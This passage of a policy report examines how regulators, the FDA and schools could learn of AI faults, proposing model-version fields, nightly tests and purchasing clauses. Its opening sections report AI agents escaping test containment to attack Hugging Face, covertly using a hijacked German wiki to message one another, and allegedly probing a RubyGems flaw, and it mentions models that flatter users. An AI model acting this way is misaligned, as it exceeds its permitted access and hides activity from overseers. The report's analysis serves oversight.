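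The AI Office was much less likely to hear promptly about incidents that the company had not made public. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it for two months to message one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reported that the company had stayed quiet about it.

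Accounts differ on whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters story in which a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not give its date. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the incident. It also quotes the Commission confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a third incident, this one involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

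OpenAI could argue that it had no clear duty to report the wiki. The EU code of practice sets a reporting deadline of five days for security breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki, an abandoned website full of messages between agents, fits neither category neatly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted. A model that has started flattering its users is also hard to classify until someone can show that it has harmed a patient.

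Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting duty. Herbosch considers the attack reportable but warns that future ones may not be. MLex (2026) reported that the German lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. The exemption would not help the provider in the invented example, because its updated model was already on the market.

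None of these accounts mentions a company or the AI Office informing a health, education or financial regulator. OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), but the summary of its statement does not name them. Hospitals and banks might have wanted to know that a model could break out of a test and into another company's systems, but they and their regulators apparently had to learn it from the news.

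These incidents were also easier to discover than bad advice. Hugging Face had security staff and records of the intrusion, and the wiki's 18,000 posts were public. When a patient follows bad advice and takes an antacid at home, only the companies can read the conversation.

### Two million device reports a year

American medical device law has a much longer record of incident reporting. The FDA has required manufacturers to report device failures since 1984, and it now receives more than two million reports a year. It has long published most of them in a searchable database called MAUDE.

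A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so the FDA also hears about near misses. If the manufacturer must act urgently to protect the public, it has five working days to report. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Patients and doctors' offices, which would probably include many of the clinics that use the symptom checker, may report but don't have to.

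In a 2025 BMJ article, Everhart and colleagues examined how quickly manufacturers sent 4,432,548 initial reports between September 2019 and December 2022. About two-thirds of the reports concerned malfunctions, and 13,587 concerned deaths. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days of learning of the event. Almost 30% were late or had missing or invalid dates, and about 9% of all reports arrived after more than six months. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could reduce late reporting considerably by pressing a few companies.

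The reports contain little about AI. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices with an AI component. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them (25%), and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

Other studies suggest that the reports capture only certain kinds of AI failure. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reported safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of them. Babic and colleagues (2025) could link only 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of products accounted for almost all of these. The other devices probably have few reports because doctors rarely recognise a wrong AI output as a device failure, especially when it looks like an ordinary error of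 judgement, though the devices may instead have been very safe.

The symptom checker's fault would be hard to recognise for the same reason. A broken pump stops or sounds an alarm, but the symptom checker would give its bad advice in fluent, friendly language. Many patients with chest pain do have indigestion, so most of those who took the antacid would recover and have no reason to complain.

### Finding the model behind the product

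A hospital that does send a report describes the product it used. The FDA's form has fields for the device's brand name, serial number and model number, which here means the manufacturer's name for a type of device. It has no dedicated field for the AI model inside the device. The reporter can mention the AI model in the description of the event, but a nurse would seldom know which one it was. The symptom checker's version number would not help either, because its maker had changed nothing.

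A small calculation shows how much this missing fact can matter. Suppose ten companies sell symptom checkers built on the same model, and the FDA normally receives one report a year about each of them delaying someone's treatment. In the year after the update, it receives three about each. If one report a year is normal for a product and reports arrive independently, the chance of three or more by luck is:

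1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 8%

An analyst would have little reason to investigate a device with three reports, because if all 1,500 or so authorised AI devices had the same normal rate, about 120 of them would reach three reports in an ordinary year. But the ten symptom checkers together would have 30 reports where the FDA expected 10, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a million. The analyst could see this only if the reports recorded the shared model.

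A required field for the model's name and version would therefore be very useful for the little effort it takes. The maker's software could automatically save the model's name, the cloud host and the time of each conversation. Providers often return the exact version with each answer, even when a customer requests the model by its undated name. When they do not, the provider could use the time of the conversation to look up the version.

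Model providers could fairly object that naming the model in an incident report would link them to injuries caused by an integrator's poor instructions. The most widely used model would also attract the most reports, even if it was the safest. Regulators would therefore need each provider's usage figures before comparing providers. The FDA already warns that a report does not prove that a device caused an injury, and any count of reports by model would need the same warning.

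Regulators could introduce the field without new supervisory powers over providers. The FDA could add it to its form. In the EU, the Commission published a draft form for high-risk systems with its draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and the final version could make the field compulsory. Device authorities would need the same field in their own forms, since most reports about symptom checkers will go to them.

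### Confidential reports, shared databases and alerts

After the crash near Dulles, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their near misses. Many hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports as a neutral party. NASA removes names from the reports, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, and a pilot who reports within ten days usually avoids a penalty for an unintentional violation. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

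A similar scheme for AI could accept reports of near misses and flaws from engineers, nurses and teachers. It would suit the engineer at the symptom checker's maker who sees the nightly test fail and worries that a formal report would end the contract with the model provider. But the scheme would help much less if people mainly fear lawsuits rather than regulators' penalties. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident involving a model is not an admission of wrongdoing. An injured patient's lawyer might still ask for the report. Voluntary reports also cannot show how often a fault occurs, because nobody knows how many people saw it and did not report it.

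Public databases of AI incidents already exist. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its entry for the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has an AI-written summary and an explanation of why the monitor counts the event as an incident or a hazard, the OECD's word for an event that could have caused harm. Such a database is useful for research, but it would not include an incident involving chest pain or marking until a journalist had reported it.

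Computer security has a better precedent. Since 1999, researchers have given each publicly known software flaw a common number, so companies using different products can tell when they have the same problem. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports for AI and a centre to send them to every company affected, including providers of other models that might share the flaw. A device regulator and an education regulator could then see from a shared number that their separate complaints concerned the same flaw. The centre would have to keep some flaws confidential until providers had fixed them, but it would not need to do so for a model's tendency to agree with users about indigestion.

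Alerts from the provider to every integrator would be faster than any of these, and the provider could copy them to regulators that had asked for them. Chemical suppliers must send out revised data sheets in a similar way. Deciding when an alert is due is difficult, because a provider that fears lawsuits may wait until it is certain of a problem. A simple rule would require an alert whenever the provider withdrew or changed a model because of its behaviour. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to send one in April 2025, when it started to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. An integrator that suspected its provider of hiding a serious incident could also complain to the European Commission, which says its complaints channel covers the duty to report such incidents.

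Alerts depend on the provider learning of the fault, and the model-version field would make that more likely. If the FDA noticed 30 reports about one version, it could ask the provider a question specific enough to answer. It could also share the count with other regulators without revealing any patient's records.

### What schools have instead

Education has no equivalent of the FDA's database. A teacher who spots a wrong mark can correct it and write to the software company's support desk, which does not have to tell anyone. Schools in England must report serious breaches of personal data to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, but a marking error is not normally a data breach. A parent can complain to the school, and an American parent who suspects discrimination can complain to the Department of Education's civil rights office. These bodies would handle each complaint separately,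 and none of them collects reports of faults in teaching software.

Examinations are the main exception, because examination boards in England must promptly notify Ofqual of any event that could have an adverse effect, including on learners. If a board used the marking assistant and discovered the fault, it would have to tell Ofqual, which could then ask other boards whether they used the same model. Nobody has a similar duty for classwork or homework, where pupils would use the assistant most.

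An education ministry could set up a basic reporting form for little money, asking for the product, the date, the pupil's answer, the mark and, if the school could find it, the model version. Most teachers would probably not have time to fill it in. The software could provide better evidence without extra work, because it can record each time a teacher overrules a mark. If teachers across several hundred schools normally changed 4% of the marks and began changing 7% on the Monday after the update, the company could see the change within days. An education authority would only have to ask for the weekly figure.

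## Purchasing conditions as a source of information for schools

A school can use a purchasing condition, which is a term that a seller has to accept to win a contract, to get a figure such as the share of the software's marks that teachers overrule. If the software is free, a school or district can set the same kind of condition for permitting its use. These conditions need neither a new law nor an authority that approves products, so they suit education better than a master file does.

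A purchasing condition is narrower than a legal duty because it binds only sellers that want the contract and covers only what the contract names. If the contract for the marking assistant does not mention the model, the seller need not tell anyone when the model changes. The school also has to enforce the condition itself, by withholding payment, suing or changing supplier. An inspectorate benefits indirectly, because it can read whatever the school has received.

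### England's product standards

England's nearest equivalent to a national set of conditions is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges. Under these standards, a product for pupils should block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages or with common misspellings. It should record pupils' inputs and its responses, alert staff when pupils try to reach harmful content, and produce reports that non-experts can understand. Suppliers should test their products with a realistic range of users, fix bugs promptly and test "new versions or models of the product" before release.

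An update in January 2026 added four standards, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The manipulation standard covers products for teachers as well as pupils, and rules out "sycophancy and flattery". The invented tutor would break this standard by praising pupils' mistakes. The marking fault is harder to classify, because the assistant can give a wrong answer full marks without flattering anyone. The standard on keeping logs also fits tutoring better than marking, because it is for products that pupils use, and its examples include personal tutors but not marking tools.

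No standard requires a supplier to name the model its product uses or to tell schools when the model changes. The seller of the marking assistant could argue that it did not have to test the weekend update because it had released nothing itself. The department accepts that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain" and makes the company that deals with schools responsible for assuring that they are met. But it does not explain how a small company should get that assurance from a model provider.

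The standards are guidance, although some overlap with binding law, such as data protection law. No official body has to check products against them, so sellers assess themselves. Teachmate (2026), which reports that 2,300 schools use its AI platform, published a table of how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. Urquhart makes a similar declaration for Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*. Davies (2026), however, suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the tools in schools would not yet meet the new standards. A seller's own table is weak evidence that its product is safe, but a school could make the seller's promises enforceable by attaching the table to the contract.

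In October 2026 ministers proposed a certification scheme for educational technology. A government-funded pilot had found that schools faced a "persistent challenge" in understanding which products would meet their needs, according to *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026). *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements. A certificate issued before the weekend update would describe an earlier version of the marking assistant. But the department began consulting on the details only in November, so it could still require certified companies to name their models and report changes.

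The government also has some influence as a customer. In June it selected six British companies to help develop AI tutoring tools for schools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). It could require the same information from all six.

### Student-data agreements in the United States

American schools mostly set conditions about pupils' data. New York State's Education Law 2-d requires every vendor to sign an agreement about how it will handle student information, explain what it collects and meet recognised security standards. New York City checks this through a review called ERMA, which a tool must pass before pupils can use it, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. ERMA currently covers only privacy and security. The city also wants to assess bias, effects on equity and whether a tool helps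 pupils learn, but it could do all of this without finding out which model the tool uses.

Other states have their own rules. Shipman & Goodwin's *Anthropic Launches Free Claude for Teachers AI Tool* warned Connecticut districts that the state's student-data law applied if they entered student information into Anthropic's free service for teachers.

Many American universities send sellers a standard security questionnaire called HECVAT, which has included questions about AI since 2025. Schools have their own version. A seller can fill in the questionnaire once and send it to many customers. But the answers are self-reported, and they go out of date when the product changes.

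In September 2026 Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large teachers' union, announced terms that any American school can add to its Microsoft contract. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* outlines the terms, which become legally enforceable once they are in the contract (Fortune, 2026). They prohibit Microsoft from training AI models on student data and from tracking students. According to K-12 Dive, the company must also design its AI tools to avoid "harmful or manipulative experiences" for students. A district could perhaps use that term to complain about an AI tutor that flatters pupils. The AFT lists privacy first among the standard's three priorities. Neither the union nor Microsoft has publicised any term about identifying the model or giving notice when it changes.

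Companies do not always know what data their own tools might collect, so even a data agreement can leave some of it out. Anthropic had pledged to follow the union's guidelines and to align its service for teachers with the federal law on pupils' records. In August it clarified that teachers who uploaded pupils' work without further approval from their district might still break that law, because the work could identify individual pupils (Education Week, 2026).

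### The restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI up to eighth grade (about age 14). It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). High school pupils can use AI in some career courses and in five approved pilots. Teachers can use it to plan lessons but not to grade. A New York primary school therefore couldn't use either half of the invented assistant.

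The same day, Los Angeles announced that it had blocked generative AI on district laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 pupils, to the surprise of school board members (Dale describes the meeting in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Pupils aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also blocked or limited chatbots, according to Stateline reporter Robbie Sequeira.

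Neither city has announced a test that products must pass before it lifts the restrictions. New York's moratorium covers the 2026–27 school year, and a group that includes pupils, parents, teachers and experts will recommend policies in April 2027. Los Angeles will keep its restrictions while it reviews teaching uses and safeguards, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive, and a committee of its school board is due to meet until April.

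A ban could be a strong purchasing condition, because sellers lose a large market until they satisfy the buyer. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, argued in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features of their products. But companies need to know what the buyer requires. If New York offered to readmit AI tutors whose sellers named the model, gave notice of changes and published their test results, sellers would have a good reason to do all three.

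The bans also showed how little districts know about the AI they already have. Eight days before term, New York had not made clear which tools its ban affected (Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, 2026). Klein found generative AI in presentation software, translation tools, programs that read text aloud, and Google's search results. A district that had required every seller to name its models would already have had most of the list of affected tools. In April, the Los Angeles school board decided to review all the district's classroom technology contracts, and the district could build such a list from a report on them (Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*).

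English schools have the same problem. In response to a parliamentary question in April about whether schools and parents are told about AI features in products such as Google Workspace, the minister pointed to the product standards (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). Those standards require a product's purpose to be stated, but not the model it uses.

Under UK and EU data protection law, a company that processes pupils' data for a school needs the school's authorisation to pass the data to another company, and generally has to notify the school before adding or replacing one. If the marking assistant sends pupils' answers to a model provider, the school should be able to find out the provider's name. But these rules would not require the seller to tell the school if the provider replaced one version of the model with another, as it did in the weekend update.

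### Five clauses for the marking assistant

A school could fill this gap by writing its own purchasing conditions. The five clauses below would have prepared the school for the hypothetical fault or exposed the fault.

| Clause | What the school would have gained | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| The seller names the model, its provider and its cloud host, and states whether it uses a dated version | A warning, before buying, that the model could change at any time | About an hour's work, and competitors may learn which model it uses |
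| The seller uses a dated version where one exists, and gives ten school days' notice before changing it | Protection from the update until the seller chose to adopt it | It loses automatic improvements and must test again whenever the provider retires a version |
| Every night, the seller has the assistant mark the same 200 unpublished answers, half of them confident but wrong, and reports any marked change the next working day | News of the fault on Monday | About £730 a year, and two or three days of a teacher's time to write the answers |
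| The seller stores the model version with each mark and reports every week how many marks teachers overrule | A list of the work to mark again | Little storage, some programming and possibly embarrassing figures |
| The seller tells all its customers about a confirmed fault within two working days, passes on its provider's warnings, and lets schools share them with regulators | A warning even if another school found the fault first | Possible loss of customers, and a lawyer's time to check its contract with the provider |

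The nightly test would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. If the assistant usually gave credit for four of the 100 wrong answers and suddenly gave it for 30, the change would be obvious without statistical analysis. If the seller pays a penny for each answer the model marks, testing 200 answers a night costs £2. A seller that used a dated version would also have to test the new version before adopting it, because the nightly test would cover only the old one.

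The sharing clause matters most to regulators because an education regulator could ask 50 schools for their weekly figures and compare them, without any power over the seller. If the contract had no such clause, a confidentiality agreement might prevent the school from warning Ofsted or neighbouring schools about the fault.

### When the seller's own supplier will not answer

A small company cannot pass on information that its model provider withholds. If schools' contracts required a full list of the model's failure modes, schools would lose some of their most honest suppliers, who would have to turn the contracts down. Less careful sellers might sign and hope that nobody checked.

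Four of the five clauses avoid most of this problem because the seller can run tests, keep logs and name the model without the provider's help. The second clause depends on the provider offering dated versions, which the provider can still withdraw. For other information, the contract could require the seller to ask the provider and to report any refusal in writing. A school choosing between two marking assistants could then prefer the one whose provider answers questions. In the EU, the written agreements under the AI Act should also give sellers of high-risk products a legal basis for asking.

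Some schools could avoid the gap by dealing directly with a model provider. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* describes a service with its own terms for schools, so a district would deal with the company that holds the model's test records. But the advertised terms concern privacy and training on teachers' conversations, and the service is for teachers only. A district would still have to negotiate for information about the model, and a provider with millions of customers has little reason to negotiate with a single district.

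### Buying and assessing together

Few schools can insist on five extra clauses on their own. If a lawyer charged £2,000 to draft and negotiate them, the fee could exceed the price of the software. Four hundred schools sharing the fee would pay £5 each, and the seller would have one set of terms to read.

Student-data agreements show that districts can share contract terms. The District Filing, a guide to AI tools for schools, describes an addendum that districts sign with MagicSchool, which sells them AI software. A public registry publishes the signed copies. The standard national agreement for student data also lets a seller offer one district's terms to others in the same state. A district could adopt a clause about model changes in the same way.

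The agreement between Microsoft and the AFT is better evidence of bargaining power. Since 1 November, any district has been able to add the agreement's terms to an existing contract without renegotiating the rest, so a small rural district can get terms it could not have won alone. But when the union announced the agreement, only Microsoft had accepted the standard. Microsoft also describes the commitments as principles it has long championed, so it may have given up little. Notice of every model change and a list of known faults would be a bigger concession, and the agreement does not show that a union or a group of districts could win it.

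Shared assessments save schools from each checking the same product. The UK Safer Internet Centre, a group of online safety charities, accredits the filtering systems that schools use. Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* explains that the Centre's assessments help schools understand how these systems perform. The scheme does not cover monitoring or guarantee that a filter works, so schools still have to test their own systems. Recent press reports have described children finding pornography and self-harm material on school devices, but they do not show whether accredited filters work better than others.

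The EDDS Institute argued in evidence to Parliament that certification schemes and purchasing frameworks rely heavily on sellers' own documents and that independent checks of how systems behave are limited. The marking fault illustrates the problem, because the seller's documents would have been equally accurate before and after the update. A monthly test by an examination board would reveal the change without relying on the seller's honesty, and one board could run it for every school that uses the assistant.

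### Chatbots that no school bought

Many pupils do their homework with a consumer chatbot under terms that they or their parents accepted with a click. The school is not a party to that contract and cannot add conditions to it. Los Angeles blocks AI on its own devices, and on personal devices when a pupil signs in to a district profile. Otherwise, Dale reported, the district has no mechanism or policy to stop pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices. In November the minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in English schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026), but keeping chatbots out of schools would not affect what pupils use at home.

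Information from the products that schools do buy could still help these pupils. If the nightly test showed that a model had started accepting wrong answers, teachers could warn pupils that a chatbot from the same provider might do so too. The warning might be wrong, because the chatbot has its own instructions and may use a different version of the model. A teacher could check in a few minutes by telling the chatbot, incorrectly, that a tree gets most of its mass from the soil and seeing whether it agrees.
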